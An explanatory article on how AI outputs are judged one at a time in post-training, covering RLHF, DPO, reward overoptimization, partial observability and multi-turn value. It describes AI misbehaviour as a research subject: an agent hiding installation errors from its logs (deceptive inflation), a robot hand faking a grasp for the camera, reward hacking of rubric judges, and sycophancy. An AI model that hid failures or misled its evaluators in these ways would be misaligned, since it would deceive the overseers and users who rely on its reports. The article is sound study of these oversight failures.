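# The limits of judging AI outputs one at a time

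## How single outputs are judged and what the judgements are used for

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, programs that write text piece by piece. A developer makes such a model in two stages. Pretraining fits the model to an enormous body of text, so that it can continue almost any passage plausibly. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant, and for this the developer needs a measure of how well the assistant behaves. Usually a judge, who may be a person or another model, provides that measure by looking at a single output and giving an opinion of it. An output is whatever the judge receives as one item, most often a reply to a question but sometimes a program, a report or a proof.

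A per-output judgement is an opinion of a single output, normally formed without seeing what the output led to or what the same model wrote for anyone else. Developers train the model on these judgements so that it produces more outputs of the kind judges like, and consult them when deciding whether to release a new version.

### Units and forms of judgement

The smallest unit commonly judged is one reply to one prompt. In a longer exchange, each reply is a turn, and a judge can rate the latest turn in light of the earlier ones or rate the whole conversation. When a model works as an agent, carrying out a task over many steps by running commands or editing files, the whole sequence of steps is called a trajectory. A judge can look at the end product alone or at the full record. *RUBAS* (2026), a method for training safer agents, applies its criteria to the full record. The largest unit is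 the policy, which is the model seen as a rule for choosing what to do next. A judge can see only samples from a policy, and some of its properties, such as how often it refuses harmless requests, exist only as frequencies over many samples.

The opinion can take several forms. The crudest is the thumb up or thumb down that a ChatGPT user can click under a reply. A rating scale records more detail. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026), Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues had people rate their own chatbot conversations on a five-point scale for usefulness, clarity, harmlessness, relevance, accuracy and trustworthiness. Much training data consists of choices between two outputs. People find it easier to choose consistently than to score consistently, but a choice doesn't show how good either output was, and the better of two bad replies is still recorded as the preferred one. A rubric is a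 list of criteria written for a particular prompt. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) gives factual correctness, tone and presentation as typical criteria. The judge checks the output against each criterion, and the developer combines the results into one number.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) made such judgements a standard training tool. Reinforcement learning adjusts a policy by trial and error so that it collects more reward, a number that normally comes from the environment, such as the score in a video game. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) looked for a way to train when no such number is available. They used simulated robots and Atari games but hid the true score from the learning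 program. Contractors watched pairs of clips of the program's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and said which was better, that the two were equal, or that they could not compare them. Each answer took three to five seconds on average. The researchers then fitted a reward model, a second network that predicts human judgements, and used its predictions as the reward.

While the policy acted, people compared clips of its behaviour and the reward model was trained on the new comparisons. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time. According to *Learning from human preferences* (2017), OpenAI's announcement of the work, writing a reward function for backflips by hand took two hours and produced a less elegant flip.

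Language-model developers kept this loop but replaced the clips with written replies. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) describe the usual steps in *Direct Preference Optimization*. The developer first fine-tunes the pretrained model on examples of good answers. That model then writes two replies to each of many prompts, and people pick the better reply in each pair. The developer fits a reward model to these choices, then uses reinforcement learning to train the policy to write replies that the reward model scores highly. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) note in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that developers repeat this cycle in practice. Repeating it lets judges compare new behaviour that the policy develops during training. When Christiano and colleagues instead gathered all their comparisons at the start, the policy developed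 behaviour that no judge had compared. The resulting Pong player sometimes avoided losing points but never scored any, which led to extremely long rallies.

Fitting a reward model to choices requires a rule that connects scores with votes. The common one is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952. If the reward model gives reply A the score rA and reply B the score rB, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB))).

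If 75% of judges prefer A, then 1 + exp(−(rA − rB)) equals 4/3, so exp(−(rA − rB)) is 1/3 and the scores differ by ln 3, about 1.1. If 90% prefer A, the difference is ln 9, about 2.2. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it until its score differences predict the recorded votes as well as possible.

The formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding five points to the score of every reply to a prompt changes none of the predicted votes, so a reply with a high score beats its rivals for that prompt but may still be poor. The size of a difference reflects how far judges agree, which can be a poor guide to how much is at stake. If 99 judges in 100 prefer A for its slightly neater layout, the gap is ln 99, about 4.6. If B contains a dangerous error and only 75 in 100 choose A, the gap is ln 3, about 1.1.

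Judges also make mistakes. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming that a judge answers at random 10% of the time, which caps the predicted agreement on any pair at 95%. This accounts for random errors, such as slips and inattention. It doesn't account for errors that most judges make in the same direction, because these look exactly like preferences in the data.

In the last step, the policy writes replies, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring replies more likely. Developers subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, so training maximises the average score minus β times the drift. Here β sets the strength of the penalty, and the drift is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far two probability distributions differ. One purpose of the penalty is to keep the policy close to the kind of text on which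 the reward model is accurate. Rafailov and colleagues give the exact solution, which multiplies the starting model's probability for each reply by exp(r/β), where r is the reply's score, and rescales the results so that they sum to one.

In the 75% case, setting β = 1 triples the odds of writing A rather than B, compared with the starting model. Setting β = 0.1 multiplies them by 3¹⁰, or about 59,000. Actual training only approximates the exact solution, but a weak penalty can still lead the model to follow a preference practically every time, even though a quarter of the judges did not share it.

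Rafailov and colleagues proposed direct preference optimisation, which removes the separate reward model. They rearranged the solution so that a reply's score is β times the logarithm of how much likelier the trained policy is to write it than the starting model, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Two replies to the same prompt share that term, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula, which then predicts the votes from the policy alone. The developer can therefore fit the policy directly to the votes, raising the probability of the chosen reply relative to the rejected one, with the largest adjustments for pairs that the policy currently has in the wrong order. In their tests on models of up to six billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), the method did at least as well as ordinary RLHF in summarising and single-turn dialogue. It saves a good deal of computing,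 but it uses the same votes, so any mistakes in them still go into the policy.

### Judgements that decide a launch

People also rate finished models. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company checks an update to ChatGPT. Staff run the candidate through sets of test questions and safety evaluations, and experienced employees talk to it. OpenAI then runs an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing it with the old one on thumbs up and down, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. In April 2025, good results of this kind helped persuade OpenAI to launch an update of GPT-4o. It began withdrawing the update within days because the model had become sycophantic, telling users what they wanted to hear.

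The same votes can be used to evaluate models and to train them. On ChatbotArena, a public website, visitors enter a prompt, look at the outputs of two models and say which is better. Developers and researchers cite the results as a measure of model quality, and Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used the same votes to fit a reward model in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. But voting provides little independent check on a model trained on votes. If voters tend to overlook a certain kind of error, training on their votes does nothing to discourage it, and a later round of voting will probably not reveal it either.

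### What laboratories use besides human votes

Human votes now supply only part of the training signal. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) distinguishes three sources of reward in current post-training: human feedback, automatic checks, and rubrics applied by an AI judge. Automatic checks suit mathematics and programming, where a computer can compare an answer with a known solution or run a program against tests. Rubrics are used for open-ended work, which can't be checked this way.

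*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, describes using simple rules and test cases for tasks that are easy to verify. For other tasks, DeepSeek dropped the conventional reward model, which needs many human annotations. Instead, the model being trained judges answers against rubrics, and DeepSeek trains its judging along with its answering. DeepSeek says this requires only a small, varied set of human annotations. American laboratories have published less detail. OpenAI's listed considerations include whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether users like them, and whether they follow its Model Spec, a document that sets out how its models should behave. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, names a written constitution as the standard for post-training and mentions that crowd workers still do preference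 selection.

These changes mostly affect who or what does the judging. A test suite runs on one program and an AI judge with a rubric typically reads one reply, so the unit being judged is often still a single output, though DeepSeek's judge and the one in RUBAS can score trajectories. Automatic checks are an improvement where they apply, because fatigue and a confident tone don't affect a comparison with a known solution. But they settle only correctness, and the developer still has to decide what else to reward, such as style or length.

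AI judges with rubrics are less secure than automatic checks. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines them for reward hacking, which means scoring well on the training signal without doing what the signal was meant to measure. It compares the judge used in training with a panel of stronger judges, on the same replies and criteria, and counts the cases in which the training judge gives credit and the panel refuses it. These cases are errors of judgement much like a person's, but they are easier to produce in large numbers.

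### Why developers judge locally

The first reason is that short clips take less human time to judge. Christiano and colleagues estimated that comparing whole trajectories, as some earlier researchers had asked people to do, would take about ten times as much human time per comparison as comparing short clips. With 700 human comparisons, their method came close to ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward across a set of simulated robot tasks, although the judges saw less than 1% of what the program did. They also found that longer clips were more informative per clip but less informative per frame, and that cutting clips below one or two seconds saved the judges no time, so the best clips were short but longer than a single frame.

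Long conversations take longer to read, so a developer with a fixed budget who includes more of them in a chatbot's feedback data gets fewer or worse judgements overall. Casper and colleagues regard this trade-off as inherent and expect RLHF to work less well in long conversations as a result.

A judge can also rate a reply as soon as it appears, whereas the results of medical or career advice may take months to emerge, if anyone records them at all. A training run that had to wait for those results would have far less feedback to use.

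Judging individual steps also makes it easier to assign credit. If a task takes fifty steps and the developer scores only the final result, the score does not show which steps earned it, and the training algorithm needs many repetitions to identify them. A judgement of one step applies directly to that step. In Enduro, a racing game, the score rewards overtaking other cars, which a program acting at random seldom manages. The human judges in the 2017 experiments gave credit for any progress towards overtaking, and the program that learned from their judgements beat a standard algorithm that learned from the score. Besides saving repetitions, the judges supplied knowledge about how to reach a good result that the result alone did not contain. This is a serious advantage, provided the judges are right about how to reach that result.

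### True value, approval and the training signal

OpenAI's 2017 announcement also reported a failure. The researchers were training a robot hand to grasp an object, and the judges watched it through a camera. The robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The judges' answers were reasonable given what they could see. The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to estimate.

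Wen and colleagues separate three quantities that are often all called "reward". The first is true value, meaning how good an output is by the developer's standard, whether or not a judge can tell. Establishing it usually takes several experts working without a time limit, which is too expensive for large-scale training. The second is approval, the judgement the output actually receives, normally from one person with limited time. The third is the training signal, a cheap automatic substitute for approval, such as a reward model's score. In their programming task, a program had true value if it passed a full set of tests (34 on average), approval if a student accepted it after at most ten minutes, and the training reward if it passed the two simplest tests. In their experiments, training on such signals raised approval but barely changed correctness.

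Each of these quantities is easier to obtain than the one before it, but each substitution can introduce error. More comparisons and a larger reward model bring the training signal closer to approval, but they don't bring approval closer to true value, because the additional comparisons come from judges with the same limitations. For example, a thousand judges would have misjudged the robot hand as easily as one if they had all watched it through the same camera.

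Approval can differ from true value in four main ways. One is that the judge may be unable to see the relevant facts, as with the robot hand. Casper and colleagues consider this problem tractable, meaning that developers can reduce it while still using RLHF. The white lines are an example of such a reduction.

A judge may also have all the relevant information and still be unable to tell whether the output is right, because the proof is too difficult or the program too long to check in the time available. Casper and colleagues call this problem fundamental, meaning that a full solution would have to come from outside RLHF. They say the same of outputs that mislead the judge, for instance by sounding confident when they are wrong.

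A judge can also understand an output perfectly without knowing what will follow from it. Gebreegziabher and colleagues give the example of a student who asks a chatbot for affordable places to travel and rates the conversation as soon as it ends. She has not yet looked at a booking site or made the trip, so her rating can only express her first impression of the advice.

Finally, a fault may exist only across many outputs. Rafailov and colleagues note that the penalty for drift serves partly to stop a policy from collapsing onto one high-scoring answer. Suppose a collapsed model gives the same good suggestion to every novelist who asks for a heroine's name. A judge who reads one of those replies has no reason to mark it down.

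## Theory of judges who see or understand only part of the work

The judges of the robot hand could see only what the camera showed. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) built a mathematical model of such cases in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. They expected these cases to become common because assistants do more and more of their work out of the user's sight, and users can rate only what they see. ChatGPT can read web pages that the user never opens, and a software agent can run hundreds of commands and return a short log.

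### What training rewards when the judge sees a log

In the model, an agent passes through a sequence of states, called a trajectory, whose true value is the sum of the rewards for those states. The judge sees only the observation that each state produces, such as the lines that a command adds to a log, and has to infer what probably happened. Lang and colleagues represent this inference as a belief, which gives a probability to every trajectory that could have produced a given log. The judge's score for the log is the average true value of those trajectories, weighted by their probabilities.

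Votes then follow the Bradley-Terry formula, applied to the scores of the two logs. Such a judge has stable preferences but makes random mistakes when two logs have similar scores.

Ordinary RLHF treats a vote for a log as a vote for the trajectory that produced it. This would do no harm if judges saw everything, because enough votes would determine the true value of every trajectory up to a constant, and therefore the best policy. When judges see only logs, the votes determine the scores instead. Training then favours the policy with the highest average score, whose work looks best to someone with the judge's beliefs.

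This result requires unlimited votes and deterministic observations, meaning that a given state always produces the same observation. Problems arise because different states can still produce identical observations. The result also holds for direct preference optimisation.

A trajectory's overestimation error is the amount by which its score exceeds its true value, or zero if it doesn't. Its underestimation error is the amount by which its true value exceeds its score, or zero if it doesn't. A policy's overestimation and underestimation errors are the averages of these errors over the trajectories it produces.

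A policy shows deceptive inflation, relative to a reference policy, if it has both a higher overestimation error and a higher average score. The agent need not intend to deceive; the policy only has to give the judge systematically false beliefs and score better because of them. A policy shows overjustification if it has both a lower underestimation error and a lower true value. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends all of a weekly one-hour meeting with a supervisor proving how much work got done, which leaves the supervisor better informed but takes up time that would be better spent discussing what to do next.

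### An installer that can hide its errors

In the paper's main example, an agent installs software and can discard a command's error messages by adding a short suffix to the command. The version below simplifies the logs and uses invented numbers.

Suppose half of all installations succeed. A success is worth 10 to the user. A failure is worth 0 if the log contains an error, and −2 if it doesn't, because the user will waste time finding out that it failed. The plain command prints nothing when it succeeds and an error when it fails. With the suffix, the log is clean either way. The judge believes that an installation with a clean log has succeeded with probability 0.8.

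A clean log therefore scores 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−2) = 7.6. An honest agent, which uses the plain command, is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5 on average but scores 0.5 × 7.6 + 0.5 × 0 = 3.8. An agent that suppresses errors is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−2) = 4 on average but scores 7.6 every time, so training on the judge's votes selects it over the honest agent even though it is worth less.

Both agents have an underestimation error of 1.2, because the judge gives each real success 7.6 instead of 10 and half of the attempts succeed. The honest agent has no overestimation error. The suppressing agent has an overestimation error of 4.8, because half of its attempts are hidden failures that are worth −2 but get 7.6, an excess of 9.6. Its overestimation error and its score are both higher than the honest agent's, which makes this deceptive inflation.

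A more sceptical judge can still reward agents for hiding errors. If q is the judge's probability that a clean log means success, a clean log scores 10q − 2(1 − q), or 12q − 2. The suppressing agent receives this score every time, while the honest agent receives it half the time and 0 otherwise. Hiding errors therefore raises an agent's average score whenever 12q − 2 is positive, or q exceeds 1/6. A judge who knew the real success rate and assumed that every agent suppressed its errors would have q = 0.5 and would still reward hiding.

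Below 1/6, hiding errors no longer raises the agent's score, but only because the judge scores a clean log lower than an error message. An agent that deliberately broke the installation and reported the failure would then outscore the honest one.

Overjustification appears once the agent has a way to prove its success. Suppose a verbose command prints a long confirmation that annoys the user and reduces the value of a success from 10 to 9. A judge can tell from the log whether the command succeeded, so the command's score equals its true value of 4.5.

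| Command | True value | Score if q = 0.1 | Score if q = 0.5 | Score if q = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 5 | −0.4 | 2 | 3.8 |
| Errors suppressed | 4 | −0.8 | 4 | 7.6 |
| Verbose | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

The verbose command scores highest when q is below about 0.54, and suppression scores highest when q is above that. The plain command is the best of the three for the user, but it never scores highest, whatever the judge believes.

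In Lang and colleagues' example, the agent first installs graphics drivers, worth 1, and may then try to install CUDA, a package that needs them. A successful CUDA installation adds 10 and leaves a message in the log. A failure subtracts 5, and hiding the failure subtracts a further r. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, either the agent never tried to install it or it failed and hid the error. When the attempt is worth making, training favours hiding failures unless a judge who sees no mention of CUDA puts the probability of a hidden failure above 5/(5 + r). With r = 1 the threshold is 5/6, so training still favours hiding failures when the judge thinks a hidden failure is 80% likely.

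The agent should not try to install CUDA if the chance of success is below one in three. Ordinary RLHF never finds this policy as long as success is possible at all. A silent attempt that succeeds appears in the log, and one that fails leaves the same log as stopping would, so trying never looks worse to the judge than stopping.

Lang and colleagues checked these thresholds by training on the votes of a simulated judge. In the CUDA example, the learned policy switched exactly at the calculated threshold. In a companion example, where the agent could choose verbose logging, the learned policy differed from the prediction in four of the settings they tried. Both examples have only a handful of states, so the agreement confirms little beyond the algebra.

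### Why training fails in one of these two ways

Lang and colleagues prove in their Theorem 4.5 that when partial observability leads training to a wrong policy, that policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The result requires deterministic observations, among other assumptions. The wrong policy is optimal by score but not by true value, and its failures are measured relative to a policy that is optimal by true value but not by score.

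The proof is short. For every trajectory,

score − true value = overestimation error − underestimation error,

because at most one of the two errors is above zero. The same equation holds for a policy's averages. The favoured policy has a higher score and a lower true value than the truly optimal one, so its score exceeds its true value by more (or falls short by less). That can happen only if overestimation has gone up or underestimation has gone down. A rise in overestimation, together with the higher score, is deceptive inflation. A fall in underestimation, together with the lower true value, is overjustification.

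At q = 0.8, the score minus the true value is −1.2 with the plain command and 3.6 with the suppressing command, and the whole increase of 4.8 is overestimation. The theorem excludes ties because the definition of deceptive inflation requires a strictly higher score.

The theorem doesn't imply that training will go wrong. Training can still pick the best policy when the judge misjudges every trajectory, as long as the judge's scores rank that policy first. Lang and colleagues construct cases in which the optimal policy's work looks better than it is, and others in which a bad policy's work looks worse than it is. Showing that judges overestimated the work is therefore not enough to show that training on their votes picked the wrong policy.

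The proof also concerns policies that are exactly optimal, and real training stops well short of that. The penalty β for drifting from the starting model affects how often a trained agent suppresses errors. With the plain and suppressing commands at q = 0.8 and β = 1, the exact solution multiplies the odds of suppression by exp(7.6 − 3.8), or about 45. An agent that suppressed errors once in a thousand runs before training would then do so in about 4% of runs. At β = 0.1 it would do so practically always. How often a real model hides failures after training depends on such settings and on whether the model ever tries hiding them, neither of which the theorem covers.

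Some of the assumptions make the judge more capable than a real person. The judge is assumed to assign probabilities to every possible sequence of states in a computer and average over them, which nobody does. Lang and colleagues accept this and regard their judge as an optimistic case, because real people will make further mistakes.

Assuming a fixed belief, by contrast, probably makes the problem look worse than it is. The model's judge never learns from experience, whereas a user who finds two broken installations behind clean logs will trust the third clean log less. If the judge knew which policy produced each log and reasoned perfectly, the problem would disappear. In the installer example, this judge would treat a clean log from the honest agent as certain success and one from the suppressing agent as an even chance of success. Their average scores would then be 5 and 4, which match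 the true values. Lang and colleagues prove that this holds in general, but call the case unrealistic. The policy changes constantly during training, and the judge would have to know about every change.

A judge who can't know the policy may not succeed by voting strategically, that is, by marking down whatever the agent seems to be exploiting. Lang and colleagues describe an agent with three actions, A, B and C, of which C is the best. C usually looks the same as B, but occasionally fails and produces the result of A. If the judge favours the look that B and C share, training picks B, because B produces it every time. If the judge favours the other look, training picks A, so no pattern of votes leads to C.

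### Working back from the judge's beliefs

Part of the problem is that the developer treats each vote as a judgment of what the agent did, when the judge was voting on what the agent seemed to have done. Lang and colleagues therefore ask what a developer who knew the judge's beliefs could learn from the votes.

In the installer example, let s be the value of a success and h the value of a hidden failure, with a visible failure fixed at 0. The developer knows that q = 0.8 and learns from the votes that a clean log scores 7.6. So

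0.8s + 0.2h = 7.6.

The true values, 10 and −2, fit this equation, but so do s = 7 and h = 10. If the second pair were the true values, the agent should suppress its errors. So the developer can't tell which policy the judge would want, even knowing exactly how the judge reads a clean log.

A log that the judge reads differently can determine s and h. Suppose some clean logs show the installer finishing suspiciously fast, and the judge puts the probability of success for these at 0.3. They score 1.6, which gives a second equation, 0.3s + 0.7h = 1.6. The two equations have one solution, s = 10 and h = −2. This works even if the judge's probabilities are wrong, as long as the developer knows what they are.

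Lang and colleagues use "ambiguity" to mean the uncertainty that remains after all possible votes. It is the set of changes to trajectory values that leave every log's score unchanged and that some assignment of rewards to states could produce. In symbols, it is ker B ∩ im Γ, where the matrix Γ converts state rewards into trajectory values and the matrix B converts trajectory values into log scores. If this set contains only zero, the votes determine every true value up to a constant.

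If rewards depend only on states, the inference can still succeed when a log has two explanations, because the same states may appear in other trajectories that the judge can identify. This happens in the companion example with verbose logging. But in the CUDA example, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors. The judge's votes give information only about an average of the values of these two cases, so a reward function that gives a very high reward to success with suppression fits the votes perfectly.

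Lang and colleagues ran four small simulations. Ordinary RLHF reached the wrong policy in all four, while training that took the judge's beliefs into account reached the right one in three. They attribute one of those three successes to luck, because their theory did not determine the answer in that case.

Developers would know the judge's beliefs only roughly. Lang and colleagues prove that when there is no ambiguity, a small enough error in the assumed beliefs causes only a limited error in the inferred values, but that error can still be large. Suppose the judge's real probability for the suspiciously fast logs is 0.35 and the developer assumes 0.3. The developer then infers that a hidden failure is worth about −1, which is one point off but has the right sign. Now suppose instead that the second kind of log looks much like the first, and the developer assumes 0.75 when the judge's real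 probability is 0.8. The mistake is again 0.05, but the developer now infers that a hidden failure and a success are both worth 7.6. The inference is worse because logs that the judge reads in nearly the same way do little to narrow down the values.

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) replaces beliefs about whole trajectories with beliefs about features, which are closer to how people think. For example, a judge may notice that a program is simple or contains a syntax error. Each feature has a strength and a weight, and the true value of an output is the sum of each feature's actual strength times its weight. The judge's score uses the same weights but the strengths that the judge perceives, so the model also covers a judge who sees the complete output and misunderstands it.

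In one of their examples, a reviewer rates four programs and overlooks a vulnerability in one of them. She believes none of the four has a vulnerability, so her ratings would be the same whether she hated vulnerabilities or loved them, and they are consistent even with a reward function that rewards insecure code. Suppose she then rates a fifth program, which has the same real features as the one she misread, and this time she spots the vulnerability. The difference between her ratings of these two programs is exactly the weight she gives to a vulnerability. She is still wrong about the earlier program, but a developer who knows that she missed the flaw there can recover all her weights. A developer who doesn't know this would see that she rated the same kind of program high once and low once, and would have to treat the difference as inconsistency.

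The general condition is that the features of every possible output must be a weighted combination of feature profiles that the judge perceives somewhere in the data. The judge must therefore recognise each kind of fault at least some of the time, because no analysis of the votes can determine how much a fault matters if nobody ever notices it.

Lang and Forré also suggest a way to apply this without writing down anyone's beliefs. Large models already represent many human concepts internally, so a developer could fit a reward model to the judge's ratings while giving it only what the judge saw, then have it score the complete record. This might be enough if the judge only lacked information. If the judge lacked skill, the reward model would have to share the judge's blind spots during training. Lang and Forré propose prompting it to think like a typical human evaluator or using an earlier,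 weaker version of it. They describe this step as the most speculative part of the plan, and they ran no experiments.

### A judge who sees everything but makes mistakes

Even a judge who reads every reply in full can rate some too high and others too low, with no pattern that a developer could model. These errors cancel out across all replies, but not among the high-scoring replies that training and selection favour.

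Suppose that the true values of a model's replies follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and that a reply's score is its true value plus an independent, normally distributed error with the same standard deviation. The model writes 16 replies to a prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest score, which is called best-of-n sampling. The scores have a variance of 1 + 1 = 2, so their standard deviation is about 1.41. The highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the chosen reply scores about 2.5 above average. Error accounts for half of the variance in scores and therefore, on average, half of this lead, so the chosen reply's true value is only about 1.25 above average. If the judge made no errors, it would be about 1.77 above average.

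The judge in this example is unbiased, yet overrates the winning replies by 1.25 on average. A developer who tests judges on ordinary replies and finds no bias can't assume they are unbiased about the replies that training has selected.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule. If a reply's score is x above average, its expected true value is above average by

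x × Var(true value) / (Var(true value) + Var(error)).

This holds when both quantities are normally distributed, and approximately when the error is small and bounded. Selection gains less when the judge is noisier, but a higher score still always means a higher expected true value, so stronger selection can't lower the expected true value of what is selected.

Gao and colleagues used a reward model with six billion parameters in place of human judges, because human votes were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed. They called this model's score the gold score and trained smaller reward models on 100,000 pairs of replies that it had labeled. They then selected replies (best-of-n sampling) or trained a model (reinforcement learning) for high scores on the smaller reward models. The gold score rose at first and later fell. For best-of-n sampling it followed d(a − bd), which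 peaks at d = a/(2b), where d is the square root of the drift from the starting model and a and b are constants for a given reward model. Reinforcement learning gave a similar curve, d(a − b log d). Larger reward models and more data raised the peak. A penalty on drift had about the same effect as stopping earlier, though Gao and colleagues warned that this could depend on their settings.

Rare large errors can produce such a fall, though independent, well-behaved errors can't. In the 16-reply example, suppose one reply in a thousand has a flaw that the judge mistakes for brilliance, so that it scores 10 although its true value is −2. A batch of 16 contains such a reply less than 2% of the time, and the average gain in true value is still about 1.2. A batch of 1,000 contains one 63% of the time, and the flawed reply always wins, so the average gain falls to about −0.4. The judge makes this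 type of error on the hidden failures in the installer example, which it heavily overrates. A policy under training can learn to produce such failures systematically rather than by chance.

The gold model in these experiments both supplied the votes and set the standard of success, so the fall in its score reflects how far the smaller reward models departed from the judge. Measuring how far a human judge departs from true value takes experiments on people, such as those of Wen and colleagues.

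*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in direct preference optimisation and related methods, which have no separate reward model to exploit. The formula for reinforcement learning fitted these methods too, with GPT-4's preferences as the measure of quality. Correcting for the length of replies, a feature that models often learn to exploit, didn't remove the fall and may have made it worse.

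*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) shows that a reward model that ranks every reply correctly is optimal for best-of-n sampling but can do worse in RLHF than a less accurate one. Accuracy here measures only whether the replies are ranked in the right order, but reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart their scores are. A judge's error count therefore only partly predicts how well training on its scores will go.

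Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) prove in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* that the achievable gain grows at most with the square root of the permitted drift or of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. In their experiments, a reward model with 70 billion parameters stood in for the human judge. As they increased the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000, the best gain followed the predicted curve closely, even when added noise changed about a third of the votes. For the smallest reward models, however, a plain logarithm fitted about equally well. If the gain were exactly proportional to the square root of the logarithm, this five-hundredfold increase in comparisons would raise it by about 40%.

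Aouad and colleagues haven't tested this on human votes. Their proof also assumes that votes depend only on true value and chance, so it doesn't cover errors that all judges share, such as trusting a clean log too much.

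## Theory of good steps that lead to bad outcomes

A judge can see each output in full, make no factual mistakes about it, and still reward the wrong one, because a reply also affects what happens next. A reply that looks good on its own may leave the user worse off than one that looks mediocre. *Beyond Single-Turn* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research on long conversations, gives the example of a clarifying question. The question may bring out a requirement that the user had not mentioned, so its quality depends partly on how it shapes later turns.

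### Reward now and value later

Reinforcement learning has standard terms for this. The immediate reward r is what a step is worth in itself. The return is the sum of the rewards from that step to the end of the task. The value V of a situation is the expected return from there if the model acts as well as possible. The action-value function Q combines them:

Q(step) = r(step) + expected V(situation after the step).

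Developers often multiply a reward that arrives t steps later by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Later rewards count in full when γ = 1, and Q equals the immediate reward when γ = 0.

In an invented example, a user asks a chatbot why a spreadsheet formula doesn't work but forgets to include the formula. The model can guess the most common cause or ask to see the formula. A judge who reads only this reply rates the guess 0.8, because it is clear and plausible, and the question 0.5, because it contains no help yet. Both ratings describe the text fairly. But the guess solves the problem 40% of the time, while the question leads to a solution 90% of the time. If a solved problem is worth 1 and an extra turn subtracts 0.05, the expected value Q is 0.4 for the guess and 0.9 − 0.05 = 0.85 for the question.

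Suppose the model initially guesses half the time, and the developer trains it on the per-turn ratings with a drift penalty of β = 0.1. The exact solution multiplies the odds of guessing by exp(0.3/0.1), or about 20, so the model now guesses 95% of the time. Its average rating rises from 0.65 to 0.79, but it solves 42% of the problems, down from 65%. If the developer instead trained it on ratings of the whole conversation, with 1 for a solved problem and 0 for an unsolved one, the exact solution would multiply the odds of asking by exp(0.5/0.1), or about 148. The model would then ask more than 99% of the time and solve nearly 90% of the problems.

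Reading the question more closely would not help the per-turn judge, because the question's value depends partly on what users do next. If half of them left without answering, asking it would solve only 45% of problems and its Q would fall to 0.4, the same as the guess's, even though its text would be unchanged.

Some multi-turn tests have the same limitation. Li and colleagues distinguish interactive tests, where the next message depends on what the model wrote, from static ones, where the conversation is fixed in advance. They classify most tests in the family of MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn dialogues, as static. A model gains nothing by asking a good clarifying question in a static test, because the next message is the same whatever it asks.

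Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) point out in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* that the developers of ChatGPT and other early chatbots trained them for conversations but treated each turn as a separate task. This amounts to setting the discount factor γ to 0, which Knox and colleagues call an unexplained decision. A developer can't work out the right γ from votes on single replies, because the reward of a single step is the same for every γ.

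Adding up the ratings of all the turns is also unreliable. Suppose the guess ends the conversation with a total of 0.8, while the question and the answer that follows it total 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.3. If we subtract 1 from every rating, the Bradley-Terry formula still predicts the same votes, but the totals become −0.2 and −0.7, so the guess now has the higher total. When conversations can differ in length, votes on single replies therefore don't determine which conversation is better.

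### Whether judges already look ahead

The judge in the example ignored the future, but real judges may not, as the Enduro comparisons suggest.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) studied this in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*. Ordinary RLHF assumes that people compare two stretches of behaviour by partial return, the sum of the rewards within each stretch. Knox and colleagues proposed that people compare them by regret, which measures how far each stretch departs from the best course available. When the results of actions are certain,

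regret = V(start) − (rewards collected + V(end)).

Suppose each move in a maze earns a reward of −1 and a robot starts five moves from the exit, so V(start) = −5. After two moves towards the exit, the regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. After two moves away from it, the regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. The partial return is −2 in both cases, so under the usual assumption people would have no preference between them. In another example, one car speeds towards a brick wall but has not hit it yet, while a second car escapes a crash with a scrape. Only the second car has lost any reward so far, yet most people would presumably prefer its driving.

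The regret of a single step is V − Q, the amount by which it falls short of the best step. The advantage is the same quantity with its sign reversed. In the spreadsheet example, asking the question has a regret of 0 and guessing has a regret of 0.45.

Judging by regret also separates good decisions from lucky ones. Suppose a gamble loses 10 half the time and otherwise wins some amount, while declining it gives 0. A judge who consistently votes by results will prefer a win to declining and declining to a loss, whether the win is worth 9 or 11. Taking the gamble is right only if the win is worth more than 10, so these votes don't show whether to take it. A judge who votes by regret prefers the better decision even when it turns out badly, and Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited votes of this kind always identify the best policies.

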